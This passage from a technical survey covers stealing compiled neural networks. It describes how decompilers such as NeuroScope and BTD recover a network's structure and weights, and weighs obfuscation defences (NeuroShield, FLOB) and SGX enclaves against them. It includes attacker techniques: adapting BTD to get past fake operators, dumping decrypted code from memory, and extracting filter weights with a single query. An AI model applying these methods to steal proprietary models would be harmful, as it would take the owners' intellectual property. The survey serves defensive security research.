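The averages over all eight executables were 72% and 86%. These figures measure how often the copy agrees with the executable, not how often it recognises what is in the picture. The weakest copies were of MnasNet and MobileNet v2 with a single scale. Li and colleagues think these networks, which have fewer weights than the ResNets, are more sensitive to small errors in the scale. The lack of training may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues describe training the multipliers only for networks with separate scales.

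Li and colleagues consider it impossible to recover a quantised network with identical scores, because converting between integers and decimals loses precision. This applies to a copy with decimal weights, but an attacker could in principle keep the integers and reproduce the program's rounding, which would give identical outputs. Such a copy would be less convenient for white-box attacks, because rounding hides the effects of very small changes, which these attacks need to calculate.

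Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a defence called TSQP that keeps the scales in a hardware-protected area and leaves the integers outside. Li and colleagues' results suggest that hiding only the scales would be a weak defence if the attacker can query the network, since a few thousand images were enough to replace them. TSQP also uses parameter de-similarity, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe as effective against model stealing.

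### Identifying operators from their data

When a device uses an interpreter, the code reveals nothing about the particular network, and the model file may be in a secret format. NeuroScope, which Wu, Zou and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, therefore analyzes each operator's numerical inputs and outputs. A convolution's output has similar patterns whichever compiler or processor the developer used.

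NeuroScope first searches the program for functions that contain deeply nested loops and vector instructions. It runs the program under a debugger to see which of these functions the network uses, and records the memory addresses their loops access. It takes the largest cluster of addresses written to as the output and the largest cluster read from as the input. Two equally large clusters of reads indicate an operator with two inputs, such as an addition.

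This rule assumes that an operator has fewer weights than inputs, which is often false for fully connected layers. The fully connected layer in the small network has four inputs and eight weights. NeuroScope still identified between 96.4% and 100% of fully connected layers in tests on real devices, but the paper does not explain how it avoids confusing weights with inputs.

A small neural network then reads the input and output as two long sequences and predicts the operator's type. It also receives simple statistics, such as the averages and the number of zeros. Many zeros in the output suggest that a ReLU follows the convolution. Adding these statistics raised accuracy on artificial test data from 88.71% to 98.13%. Separate networks predict each attribute, and NeuroScope takes a majority vote over ten inputs.

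Wu, Zou and colleagues trained these networks on 1.2 million artificial examples, so they needed no compiled programs for training. The examples cover 12 operators:

- convolution, convolution with ReLU, and fully connected layers
- average pooling and max pooling
- ReLU, softmax and addition
- concatenation and transposition
- two recurrent operators, RNN and LSTM

They tested NeuroScope on an NXP microcontroller and a more powerful Texas Instruments board. A debugger cannot show the internal steps of the Texas Instruments board's accelerator chip, so they changed the settings to run the network on the ordinary processor. This is not possible on every device. For example, Nvidia's TensorRT software for its Jetson boards has no such fallback.

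NeuroScope found all the connections correctly. It also recovered the exact structure of LeNet-5 and two recurrent networks in every trial, and that of ResNet-18 in 92% of trials on the NXP board and 99% on the other. All the errors came from confusing average pooling with max pooling. The paper gives the range of filter counts as powers of two up to 256, which is puzzling because the last convolutions in the standard ResNet-18 have 512 filters.

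NeuroScope does not recover weights, which Wu, Zou and colleagues leave to future work. To test how useful the structure is by itself, they recovered a structure of 58 operators from an image classifier that came with another NXP board in a secret format. They identified it as MobileNet v2, trained a substitute from a public copy of that network, and used the substitute to calculate adversarial images. For comparison, they did the same with ResNet-50, as an attacker who did not know the structure might. The board's classifier was right on 74.4% of the unaltered images.

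| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy, attack using MobileNet v2 | Accuracy, attack using ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 49.9% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 35.6% |

Knowing the structure helped, but having the weights seems to help much more. With the weights that DnD recovered, changes of at most 0.03 reduced a different classifier's accuracy from 88.4% to 11.4%.

The identification as MobileNet v2 is doubtful. Wu, Zou and colleagues describe the recovered structure as pairs of convolutions and ReLUs followed by average pooling and a softmax. MobileNet v2 has shortcuts, and Li and colleagues count 104 operators and 115 connections in it. A chain of 58 operators without shortcuts is closer to the first MobileNet, from 2017. Wu, Zou and colleagues had no original model to compare their result with, and the stronger attack shows only that MobileNet v2 was a better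 substitute than ResNet-50.

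## Whether obfuscation can hide the network

Most tests of these decompilers used programs that nobody had tried to disguise. A network's owner can disguise a program by obfuscation, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same results but is harder to understand. Analysis can then take more work, but the attacker can still read every instruction and every weight. If the binary is encrypted, an attacker without the key has only meaningless bytes and nothing to analyse.

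Liu and colleagues expected code obfuscation to hinder BTD's labelling of operators, and data obfuscation to disrupt the patterns it uses for the order of the weights. Later tests showed that they were too optimistic about code obfuscation, at least for general-purpose obfuscators.

### Four general techniques

An opaque predicate is a condition that looks as if it could be true or false but always gives the same result. The obfuscator fills the branch that never runs with meaningless code.

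Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks and adds a dispatcher, which reads a state variable and jumps to the block that should run next. Nested loops then look like one large switch statement. Virtualisation goes further and translates each instruction into an invented instruction set, then uses an interpreter inside the program to run the translated code.

Mixed Boolean arithmetic replaces a simple calculation with a longer one that combines arithmetic and operations on single bits. For example:

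```
x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)
```

XOR gives a 1 wherever the two numbers' bits differ, and AND gives a 1 wherever both bits are 1. In the small convolution, the program at one point adds 12 to a running total of 5. In binary these are 1100 and 0101, so XOR gives 1001, or 9, and AND gives 0100, or 4. The result is 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, the same as 12 + 5.

### Why they do little for a network

The formula works only for integers, but most networks use floating-point numbers, which the processor stores as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Applied to the stored bits of 5.0 and 12.0, it gives a negative number extremely close to zero. Ordinary obfuscators can therefore use mixed Boolean arithmetic only on a network's integer instructions, which mainly calculate memory addresses. This protection doesn't help against an attacker who records the program running, because the recording contains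 the calculated addresses.

Opaque predicates fail because any input still follows the real path through the network, so the fake code never appears in a recording. Most opaque predicates also need integers. The floating-point versions usually test whether two numbers are exactly equal, which is easy to spot.

Flattening and virtualisation hide the order of the calculations from someone reading the code, but the program still has to perform them. BTD uses backward slicing, a form of taint analysis that works backwards from one output cell through a recording of the program's run. This removes the dispatcher or interpreter and keeps the multiplications and additions.

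### The extended BTD attack

Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025) with an extended version of BTD. The tool calls each operator function separately, passing a block of random numbers for each argument, and records which addresses the function reads and writes. The block that the function writes to is its output.

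The attack then counts how often the function writes to the first output cell. If the small convolution's code sets the cell to zero and adds four products one at a time, it writes to the cell five times. On the next run, the attack records every instruction up to the fifth write. The original BTD instead stops recording after one pass of the outermost loop, but that loop is harder to find once an obfuscator has broken up the loops. The attack then applies backward slicing, symbolic execution and BTD's existing patterns to the recorded instructions to identify the operator's type and attributes.

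Zhong and colleagues compiled six networks with TVM. Three were image classifiers: an MNIST network, a ResNet and a MobileNet. The other three were the text networks FastText and ALBERT, and ESM, which processes protein sequences with the methods of a language model. They applied four obfuscators and counted how many operator functions the extended BTD and DnD could recover:

| Obfuscator | Techniques | DnD, vision | BTD, vision | BTD, language | Running time, compared with original |
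|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusor | Opaque predicates | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | Up to 1.13 times |
| OLLVM | Flattening, opaque predicates, mixed arithmetic | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1.8 to 7.1 times |
| Tigress | Virtualisation, opaque predicates | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 440 of 464 | 194 to 633 times |
| Loki | Virtualisation, mixed arithmetic | 0 of 82 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Over 1,700 times |

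BTD recovered 1,624 of 1,648 functions, or 98.5%. It missed the other 24 because the recordings exceeded a one-terabyte limit, so it might have recovered them with a bigger disk. The result for Loki is based on only ten functions, because only two of the six networks could finish running after Loki obfuscated them.

The figures cover the type and attributes of each operator. Zhong and colleagues did not rebuild the obfuscated networks and compare their outputs, because they considered the connections easy to read from the function that calls the operators.

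General obfuscation did stop DnD in three of the four cases, so it can protect against an attacker who only reads the code. It also slowed BTD, which took 38 minutes to analyse the three image classifiers without obfuscation, almost 11 hours with OLLVM and nearly a week with Tigress. But a week is not long for someone stealing a valuable network, and few owners would accept a program that runs 194 times slower.

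### Harder flattening and better readers

*FlatD* describes a stronger form of flattening than OLLVM's. In OLLVM, each block contains the number of the block that follows it, so an analyst can rebuild the original graph. FlatD combines these numbers with a secret value computed at run time and passes them through a one-way hash function. It also copies the dispatcher into every block and uses jumps whose targets the program calculates as it runs, which removes the visible loop.

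The original BTD's classifier correctly labelled between 91% and 97% of functions after OLLVM's flattening, but only 38% to 65% after FlatD. Programs obfuscated with FlatD took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long to run as the originals. In the same tests, none of a MobileNet's predictions matched the original's after OLLVM's flattening.

FlatD would probably be much less effective against the extended attack, which works from an operator's formula and doesn't need the classifier. A recording also shows where every calculated jump lands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FlatD doesn't protect the topology, attributes or weights.

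Obfuscation may be a bigger obstacle for decompilers that give a language model C-like code to read, since it makes that code much less readable. But language models can learn to read obfuscated code. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) trained a decompiler on 362,647 samples obfuscated with OLLVM. The decompiler generates 100 candidate translations and selects one, which was correct for 88.8% of obfuscated test samples. The samples were ordinary software, so this figure may not apply to neural networks.

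### How NeuroShield works

Zhong and colleagues built NeuroShield, a modified version of TVM, to remove the regularities that make networks easy to analyse. It first runs the training data through the network and records the range of each neuron, where a neuron is a single number in an operator's output. It then changes the program in three steps.

NeuroShield first fuses more operators into each function. TVM normally puts at most one complex operator, such as a convolution, in a function, along with simple ones like ReLU. NeuroShield allows up to three complex operators, or two in ESM and ALBERT, where larger groups made the program too slow. It does not fuse an operator whose output also goes somewhere other than the next operator, as at the start of a ResNet shortcut. Fusion reduced the number of functions from 82 to 33 in the image classifiers, but only from 464 to 426 in the language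 networks.

The second step inserts fake operators. In the paper's example, a function contains a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution. Across the training data, the first number in the first convolution's output always lies between 1.5 and 2.5. NeuroShield makes the next operator depend on that number:

```
n = first number in the convolution's output
if n < 1.5:         run a fake addition
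else if n < 2.5:    run the real ReLU
else:               run a fake convolution
```

If a function has two fake operators beside each of its three real ones, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths, and only one of them is right. At the ReLU, for example, a normal input leads to the real operator, but the random numbers that BTD supplies can easily lead to one of the fakes, and BTD then recovers the wrong formula.

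NeuroShield also hides some obvious signs that an operator is fake. The fake convolution in the example produces 65,600 numbers and the ReLU only 65,536, so NeuroShield adds 64 filler values to the ReLU's output. The fake operators reuse weights from elsewhere in the network, so they add no new ones.

These conditions are harder to dismiss than opaque predicates because they can be either true or false. Zhong and colleagues gave the symbolic execution tool angr five days to work out the paths in four of the networks. It succeeded for 82 of 87 functions with Fusor's predicates, but for only one of 34 with NeuroShield's.

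The third step reorders the loops. The ordinary code for the small convolution finishes one output cell before it starts the next. NeuroShield can move the loops over the output inside the loops over the filter, so that the program applies one weight to every cell before it moves on to the next weight:

| After applying | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
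| Second weight, 2 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Third weight, 3 | 17 | 23 | 35 | 41 |
| Fourth weight, 4 | 37 | 47 | 67 | 77 |

NeuroShield changes operators so that no single pass of the outer loop contains a complete calculation, and an attacker has to record nearly the whole function to get one output. It drops the change for any operator that would slow down by more than 10%.

### What it achieved and what it cost

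The table shows how many functions the extended BTD recovered with different steps switched on:

| Steps | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 (100%) | 464 of 464 (100%) |
| Reordering only | 82 of 82 (100%) | 464 of 464 (100%) |
| Fusion only | 4 of 33 (12.12%) | 265 of 426 (62.21%) |
| Fusion and fake operators | 1 of 33 (3.03%) | 201 of 426 (47.18%) |
| All three | 1 of 33 (3.03%) | 201 of 426 (47.18%) |

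Fusion provided most of the protection for the image classifiers. Reordering alone protected nothing from BTD, but it made the attack take about three to four times as long. DnD recovered no functions from the image classifiers when all three steps were on.

The protection was weaker for the language networks because they contain many operators that combine two earlier results, and NeuroShield cannot easily fuse these. The 47.18% may overstate what the attacker learns, because many of the recovered functions were simple additions or multiplications, and the figure counts an addition as much as a large matrix product.

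The protected programs took 7.8% to 36.1% longer to run, a much smaller slowdown than with OLLVM. ALBERT's figure leaves out reordering, which would have more than doubled its running time. ESM's program tripled in size, but only from about 0.24 to 0.72 megabytes, which is small beside its 30 megabytes of weights. Working memory for intermediate results grew by 3% to 42%.

A less obvious cost is that a legitimate input can also fall outside the recorded ranges. The program then runs a fake operator and may give a wrong answer:

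| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Test inputs outside a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 98.90% | 98.89% | 0.01% |
| ResNet | 86.16% | 86.10% | 0.09% |
| MobileNet | 69.13% | 69.12% | 0.01% |
| FastText | 82.03% | 82.00% | 0.03% |
| ESM | 89.31% | 85.96% | 4.04% |
| ALBERT | 92.66% | 92.20% | 0.46% |

ESM lost the most because its training set had only 4,674 examples, too few to show each neuron's full range. The problem was also worse on data from other sources, where 2.48% to 4.82% of inputs to the language networks left the ranges, compared with at most 0.20% for the image classifiers.

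Zhong and colleagues recommend widening each range by about 50%, which would have covered every input in their test sets. But a wider range also makes an attacker's random numbers more likely to lead to the real operator. They do not report how often BTD succeeds after this change.

### An attacker who adapts

The extended BTD was not designed to counter NeuroShield. NeuroShield's source code is public, so a real attacker could study it and adapt the attack.

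The attacker's simplest change would be to run the whole program on ordinary photographs and record what happens inside, instead of calling each function with random numbers. Each function would then receive realistic data from the one before it. In the tests, at most 0.20% of unfamiliar images fell outside the recorded ranges, so almost any photograph should follow the real path.

Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what a valid input looks like. The program's users may prepare the data themselves, or run the first few layers on another machine, and the attacker would see neither step. This defence is reasonable for a network split between machines, but much weaker for a phone app that contains the whole network and prepares its own images, because the attacker only has to point the camera at something to produce a valid input.

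If an attacker could get past the fake operators by using normal inputs, fusion would be the main obstacle left. The results for fusion alone suggest that BTD, without further improvement, would then recover about 12% of the functions in the image classifiers and 62% in the language networks.

An attacker could also try to separate the fused operators. Zhong and colleagues point out that finding the parts of a function without clear boundaries is hard, and that existing tools mostly look for well-known library code. But a network may offer more clues than ordinary software, because a fused function normally has to store the first convolution's results before the second convolution reads them, and a recording would show those addresses. BTD already uses matching addresses to connect separate functions, though nobody seems to have published an attack that does this inside a function protected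 by NeuroShield.

A further weakness is that NeuroShield leaves the weights unchanged in the one continuous block of memory where TVM keeps them. Without the network's structure, an attacker may not know which numbers belong to which operator. But if the owner trained a published design, the size of the block can reveal which design it was.

The weights of the ResNet in these tests fill 44,676,648 bytes, or 11,169,162 four-byte numbers. That is exactly the size of the version of ResNet18 for CIFAR-10's small images, once the compiler has merged the normalisation steps into the convolutions. NeuroShield adds only 588 bytes. An attacker who guessed the design from this size would still have to work out the order of the weights, but could check each guess by comparing the copy's outputs with the program's.

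Moving weights from a model file into the code has the same limitation. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) proposes disguising the weights, compiling them into the inference library as constants, and optionally obfuscating the library's code. This stops an attacker who only opens the model file, but not one who records what the library does with the constants as it runs.

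### Disguising the arithmetic itself

Hu and colleagues criticise NeuroShield for leaving data and operations exposed while the program runs. Their own tool, FLOB, makes mixed Boolean arithmetic work on floating-point numbers. It converts each number to an integer long enough to avoid any rounding, does the disguised calculation on the integers, and converts the result back. FLOB first breaks each multiplication into shifts and additions, because the method cannot disguise multiplication directly.

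BTD recovered only 4.51% of functions from programs that FLOB had obfuscated, and these programs produced the same outputs as the originals. But the obfuscated programs took 10 to 133 times as long to run, with an average of about 62. Even when FLOB disguised only a tenth of the floating-point operations, they took about 40 times as long on average. ResNet18 normally took 15.6 milliseconds per image in these tests, and with full protection it would take at least 1.5 seconds.

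FLOB may also have a weak point where it converts the numbers. In the paper's example, the program calls one routine to convert ordinary numbers to long integers and another to convert the result back. An attacker who recorded both routines could see 5 and 12 go in and 17 come out, without understanding the calculation in between. Hu and colleagues tested a tool that works from inputs and outputs, and it solved only 36.2% of single expressions at FLOB's mildest setting. They did not test an attack that looks for the conversion routines.

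They also did not test NeuroScope, which identifies operators from their numerical inputs and outputs. They expect FLOB's extra memory accesses to interfere with it. That is plausible because NeuroScope must first find the right blocks of memory, but FLOB would not change the numbers inside those blocks.

Small devices have the least computing power and memory to spare for these methods. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which concluded that obfuscation takes too much computation for these chips. NeuroShield's running times suggest that this conclusion may be too pessimistic for the lightest methods, although a 42% increase in working memory could still be too much for a microcontroller.

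### Packed and encrypted programs

An owner can also encrypt or pack the executable so that the file on disk contains no readable code. This works against someone who has only the file. If the key stays on the owner's server until the program starts, a stolen file is useless by itself.

Encryption protects the program only until it runs, because an ordinary processor cannot execute encrypted instructions. A small routine must first decrypt the program into memory and then jump to it. An attacker who controls the machine can stop the program after that jump and copy the readable code and weights from memory. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because the program has already been decrypted with the correct key. Zhong and colleagues describe both encryption and packing as vulnerable to dynamic analysis, and cite unpacking tools dating back to 2007.

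The owner could decrypt one function at a time and erase it after use, so that the whole program is never in memory at once. This would slow copying but protect a neural network poorly, because a single input passes through every operator. An attacker who copied each function as it appeared would have the complete network after one run. To prevent this, the owner has to decrypt the program in memory that the attacker cannot read, such as an enclave.

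## How an SGX enclave can keep the binary secret

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) is a feature of some Intel processors that gives a program a region of memory, called an enclave, which only the code inside it can read. If a network's owner can get the compiled network into an enclave without exposing it, a decompiler has nothing to analyse. The argument has three premises:

1. Decompilers for neural networks read the executable's code, and some also record the program as it runs.
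2. An enclave prevents the operating system, and anyone who controls it, from doing either.
3. The executable reaches the enclave without anyone being able to read it on the way.

The third premise takes the most work to satisfy, because SGX does not hide an enclave's code before the enclave starts.

### Where the decompilers would stop

DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX would all fail at their first step, disassembly, if they had only an encrypted file. The disassembler would still produce output, because almost any bytes can be decoded as x86 instructions, but those instructions would be meaningless. DnD would find no function that calls a series of nested loops, BTD's classifier would have no real opcodes to label, and NeuroDeX would have no size checks to read and no sensible C-like code to give its language model.

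The argument needs both the second and the third premise because the owner must hide both the file and the running program. If only the running program were hidden, DnD could still decompile the readable enclave file, since it never runs the program. BTD and NeuroDeX could not record the enclave, but an attacker with the file could copy the network's functions into an ordinary program and record that. Hiding only the file would also fail, as it does with packed programs.

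### What an enclave protects while it runs

According to Intel's overview of SGX, the processor enforces this protection even if an attacker controls the operating system, its SGX driver, the BIOS and the software that manages virtual machines. Intel (2019) explains in its developer reference that a program outside the enclave gets a dummy value if it tries to read enclave memory, whatever its privileges.

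The processor also encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory chips. The key never leaves the processor and changes whenever the machine restarts or wakes from hibernation. Someone who taps the memory, or moves the chips to another computer, gets only encrypted data.

If the small convolution runs in an enclave, BTD's recording tool, Pin, cannot insert its code there. The operating system can interrupt the enclave, but *Binary Code Retrofitting and Hardening Using SGX* explains that the processor first saves its registers inside the enclave. An administrator therefore cannot read the running total as it goes from 1 to 5, 17 and 37. The operating system still manages the enclave's memory and can time its execution. Intel states that SGX is not designed to prevent side-channel attacks.

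Developers can also start an enclave in debug mode, which lets a special debugger read its contents. Production enclaves do not allow such access. In Intel's sample code, the application outside the enclave chooses the mode, so an attacker who controls that application could request debug mode. The owner can forbid debug mode in the enclave's signature, and should also check the mode before sending the enclave any secrets.

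### Why the enclave file is readable

The operating system creates an enclave by copying code and data into it from an ordinary file, in pages of 4,096 bytes. The processor measures each page in 16 steps of 256 bytes (Bauman, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *SgxElide*). This produces the enclave's measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the contents. The developer signs the expected measurement, and the processor will not start an enclave that does not match it.

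This shows that nobody has changed the code, but anyone can still read it. Intel warns that "the algorithms used by the enclave developer will not remain secret", because an attacker can disassemble the file. If a company compiled a network with TVM, put it in an enclave and shipped the file, DnD would have everything it needs to recover the network. For the small convolution, the file would contain its four loops and the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4.

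The owner could encrypt most of the file, but some readable code would have to decrypt it. If that code contained the key, the attacker could read the key too. Each SGX processor has a different secret key, which the owner doesn't know, so the owner can't use it to encrypt a file for customers in advance.

### Sending the key after the enclave starts

The solution is to start the enclave with a public program that contains no secrets, and to send the key only after checking that this program is running in a real enclave. The check is called remote attestation. In outline:

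1. The owner encrypts the network's code and weights and distributes them with a small, readable loader.
2. The customer's machine starts an enclave containing the loader, and the processor measures it.
3. The loader and the owner's server carry out a key exchange, which lets them agree on a secret session key even if others can read their messages.
4. The processor produces a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's mode and a value that ties the report to the key exchange. An enclave supplied by Intel, called the quoting enclave, signs the report.
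5. The server checks the signature, the measurement and the mode, and whether the processor's security updates are recent enough.
6. If everything is in order, the server encrypts the network's key with the session key and sends it.
7. The loader decrypts the network inside the enclave and runs it.

If an administrator changes the loader to write the key to a file, the measurement changes and the server does not send the key. If the administrator runs the correct loader but substitutes another value in the key exchange, that value does not match the signed report.

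The owner has to trust Intel, because the signature depends on a key that Intel certifies. The owner also has to protect the server and the computer that built the network, since both hold secrets in readable form.

According to Intel's release notes (2026), version 2.28 of the development kit removed the older signature method, EPID, and kept one based on ECDSA, a standard signature scheme. The attestation sample in Intel's 2019 reference uses EPID functions, so a developer can no longer use it unchanged.

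The enclave can save the key to disk so that it doesn't have to contact the server every time it starts. It first seals the key, which means encrypting it with a second key that the processor derives from its own hardware key and the enclave's identity. Another machine therefore can't decrypt the sealed file.

The network also has to run in the enclave, not just be decrypted there. *SGXCrypter* (Tychalas, Tsoutsos and Maniatakos, 2017) describes a tool for protecting Windows programs. The tool fetches a key by remote attestation, uses it to decrypt the program in an enclave, then places the decrypted program in ordinary memory and runs it there. The key stays secret, but an attacker who controls the machine can copy or record the program. Tychalas and colleagues left running programs inside the enclave to future work.

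### SgxElide

SgxElide lets an enclave start without its secret code and restore it afterwards. The developer builds the enclave as usual. A tool then overwrites the developer's functions with zeros and saves the original code elsewhere. The developer signs this zeroed version.

SgxElide cannot erase the functions that contact the server and restore the code, or those that pass calls between the enclave and the application. To list the functions to keep, Bauman and colleagues built an enclave containing only these and their libraries, which came to 170 functions. They had first planned to let developers mark the functions to hide, but any function a developer forgot to mark would have been exposed. In one of their test programs, an implementation of the AES encryption standard, SgxElide erased 15 of the enclave's 185 functions.

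When the program starts, the application makes one call to the enclave, which contacts the owner's server. The server sends either the missing code or the key to an encrypted copy on the customer's disk. The enclave writes the code over the zeros and then runs at the same speed as an enclave without SgxElide.

Bauman and colleagues tested seven small programs: four cryptographic programs, two games and a reverse-engineering puzzle. Restoring the code took between 3.5 and 4.4 milliseconds on average. They also measured total running time for all but the games, and it was less than 3% longer than in ordinary enclaves.

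A real deployment would take longer to start. The server in these tests was on the same machine, and Bauman and colleagues had not implemented full attestation or sealing. The programs were also small, with about 75 kilobytes of code to restore. The ResNet that Zhong and colleagues used to test NeuroShield has nearly 45 megabytes of weights, which would take about 3.6 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Keeping an encrypted copy on the customer's disk would avoid that delay, because the server would send only the key.

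SgxElide hides only code, which is a more serious problem for neural networks. It erases and restores functions in the text section, which holds the file's machine instructions. Compilers usually store weights in a separate read-only data section, which SgxElide doesn't change. An attacker would find zeros in place of the small convolution's loops, but could still read its weights, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To prevent this, the owner would have to remove the weights from the file too and send them to the enclave through the same encrypted channel as the code.

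SgxElide also makes the enclave's code writable, because the enclave has to replace the zeros with the real code. If another part of the enclave has a bug that lets an attacker write to its memory, the attacker could insert instructions that copy the network out. The second version of SGX lets an enclave restore its code and then make it read-only, but the first version does not let an enclave change its memory permissions after it starts.

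### Intel's Protected Code Loader

In early 2018, Bauman and colleagues wrote that Intel offered nothing comparable to SgxElide. That April, Intel added the Protected Code Loader to its development kit. Intel's release notes up to April 2026 do not mention its removal.

The loader suits a compiled network better than SgxElide does, because it protects data as well as code. Its build tool encrypts every section of the enclave file except those needed for signing, loading or decrypting the enclave. The encrypted sections include the read-only data section, which holds the weights.

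The method uses two enclaves. A small sealing enclave obtains the key from the owner's server by remote attestation and seals it to disk. The main enclave, which contains the network, then unseals the key and decrypts its own sections before normal start-up continues. It also checks the key by comparing its hash with one stored in the file. The developer doesn't need to change the main enclave's source code, but must write the sealing enclave and manage the keys.

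Two different enclaves can share the sealed key because Intel's development kit ties sealed data to the developer who signed the enclave rather than to one exact program. Both enclaves must be signed with the same key and have the same product number. The signing key is therefore almost as sensitive as the network, because anyone who stole it could sign an enclave that unsealed the network's key on a customer's machine and revealed it.

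Intel lists the sections of the encrypted file that stay unencrypted, which include the names of functions that the enclave exports to other programs, and tells developers to keep secrets out of them. A debug build also keeps its full table of function names. If the compiler named the functions after the network's operators, those names would reveal much of the network's structure without any disassembly. Intel recommends hiding all names that the enclave does not need to export.

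The section sizes are also visible, because the tool encrypts the sections in place. As with NeuroShield, the size of the weights could reveal the network's design. An owner could prevent this by adding filler data before encryption. Hiding the size could help protect an original design but would matter little for one that is already published.

The Protected Code Loader shares SgxElide's weakness of leaving code writable. Its tool marks every encrypted section as writable, so the network's code and read-only data can be overwritten while the enclave runs.

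### Flaws in the enclave's own code

An enclave keeps other programs from reading its memory, but a bug in its own code can still leak secrets. Suppose a function in the enclave copies the small network's two scores, 8 bytes in all, to the application. If the application chooses the length and the function does not check it, an attacker can ask for 8 million bytes. The enclave then copies out whatever follows the scores in memory, which may include the weights or the code.

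Intel's software development kit can generate code that checks addresses and copies data safely across the enclave boundary. Developers can turn these checks off, for example when the data is too large to copy into the enclave at once. Intel warns that they must then do the checks themselves or risk exposing the enclave's secrets.

*Pagoda*, by Yu, Ge and colleagues, addresses flaws of this kind with execute-only memory, which holds instructions that the processor can run but the program cannot read as data. Pagoda loads an encrypted program, decrypts its code in the enclave and then keeps that code execute-only. The faulty function in the example could no longer copy out the convolution's loops.

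Pagoda, a system by Yu and colleagues, puts only the program's code in the enclave and leaves its data outside. This keeps the slowdown low, at an average of 2.1% on the SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks compared with running without an enclave. It also lets Pagoda run unmodified programs as large as the game Quake.

For a neural network, however, keeping only the code in the enclave would leave the most valuable part exposed, since the weights are data. An administrator could copy them from ordinary memory, along with each operator's inputs and outputs, which NeuroScope uses to identify operators. Moving the data into the enclave would hide it from the administrator, but execute-only memory could not protect the weights from a faulty copying function, because the network has to read them. The owner would therefore still have to make sure that the enclave's code has no such flaws.

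### Secret code and secret weights

The owner can avoid having to hide code by putting a public interpreter, or a public library of operator routines, in the enclave. The enclave then receives the network as an encrypted model file after attestation. Decompiling the enclave file would reveal only the public software. SGX already keeps data secret while an enclave runs, so this arrangement needs neither SgxElide nor the Protected Code Loader. Intel says its kit has supported its own library of neural network routines inside enclaves since version 2.8.

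A compiled network is different because its code is specific to that network. If the owner removed the weights from the file but left the code readable, DnD could still recover the operators, their connections and attributes. The possible arrangements are:

| In the enclave file | Sent after attestation | What an attacker can learn from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled network with its weights | Nothing | Structure and weights |
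| Compiled network without its weights | Weights | Structure |
| Public interpreter or library | Model file | Neither |
| Loader and encrypted network | Key | Neither, apart from clues such as size |

Sending only the weights may be enough for a company that has trained a published design on private data, and it would keep the speed of the compiled code. An owner whose design is also secret has to choose between a public interpreter and hidden compiled code.

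The interpreter is simpler to protect, but it gives up the advantages of compiling the network. It also lets an attacker study the exact code that will process the secret model. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues rely on this for a timing attack on SGX, assuming that the attacker knows which version of a public library the enclave runs and has a copy of its binary. Keeping the code secret would deny the attacker that copy.

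### What a user can verify

Attestation can also reassure the people whose data the network processes. A hospital might want proof that a diagnostic network in the cloud does not keep its patients' scans. If the interpreter is public, the hospital's experts can read its code, calculate its measurement, and check that it matches the enclave's. They don't need to see the weights, because in a well-written interpreter the weights affect only the results and cannot make the program save a scan.

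If the code is secret, the hospital can verify much less. Attestation still proves that a genuine SGX processor started a particular loader in production mode, but it cannot show what the secret code will do with a scan. Bauman and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave could pass inspection and later unpack malicious code. They suggest limiting what an enclave can do through the operating system, and using its signature to identify the developer responsible.

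The two loading methods also differ in whether the owner can change the program without changing the enclave's measurement. With the Protected Code Loader, the owner encrypts the network before signing the enclave, so the measurement covers the encrypted network and the hash of its key. Swapping in another network would change the measurement. With SgxElide, the measurement covers the zeros, and the server supplies the code later. The owner could therefore send one version to the hospital and another to an inspector under the same measurement. Putting a hash of the approved code in SgxElide's loader would prevent this.

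The owner could give the key in confidence to an independent auditor, who would decrypt the network, inspect it and publish the measurement of the approved version. The hospital would have to trust the auditor, but not the cloud provider. The auditor would also have to check that the secret code could not load more code after it started.

### Queries and the enclave's interface

A secret binary does not prevent query attacks, and how much the answers reveal depends partly on what the enclave lets the application call.

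Suppose the owner puts only the small convolution in an enclave. The attacker calls it with a grid that has a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere:

```
input        output
0 0 0        4 3
0 1 0        2 1
0 0 0
```

The output contains all four weights in reverse order, so one query is enough to steal the filter. Wang and colleagues' tool moves chosen functions from an existing executable into enclaves and lets the rest of the program call each of them. If an owner used it to protect a network's operators one by one, an attacker could steal the weights of many of them with this kind of query. The enclave should instead accept an input for the whole network and return only the final result.

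An attacker can still learn from the final results. Keeping the binary secret would have prevented Wu and colleagues' white-box attack on the NXP board, but not their weaker black-box attack.

The owner can make queries less useful to an attacker by having the enclave return only a label instead of detailed scores, or by limiting how many queries it answers. A limit is easy to enforce if every query goes through the owner's server, but much harder on a customer's machine with a sealed key, because the enclave can start without contacting the owner. The enclave could keep a count in a sealed file, but the attacker could lower the count by restoring an older copy of the file.

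## Where enclaves are available and what they cost

The easiest neural network executables to steal are on phones, microcontrollers and other devices that the attacker owns, and most of these devices don't have SGX. Where SGX is available, its overhead depends mainly on how much memory the processor can protect. That amount has grown so much since 2019 that older measurements of the overhead are now a poor guide.

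### Which processors support SGX

SGX is an Intel feature, so phones and microcontrollers with Arm processors have never had it. Intel has also removed it from its PC chips. The data sheet for its 12th-generation Core processors lists SGX as no longer supported (Intel, 2025), and Intel's customer support confirmed to X99, a user of its online forum, that the 11th-generation desktop chips lack it too.

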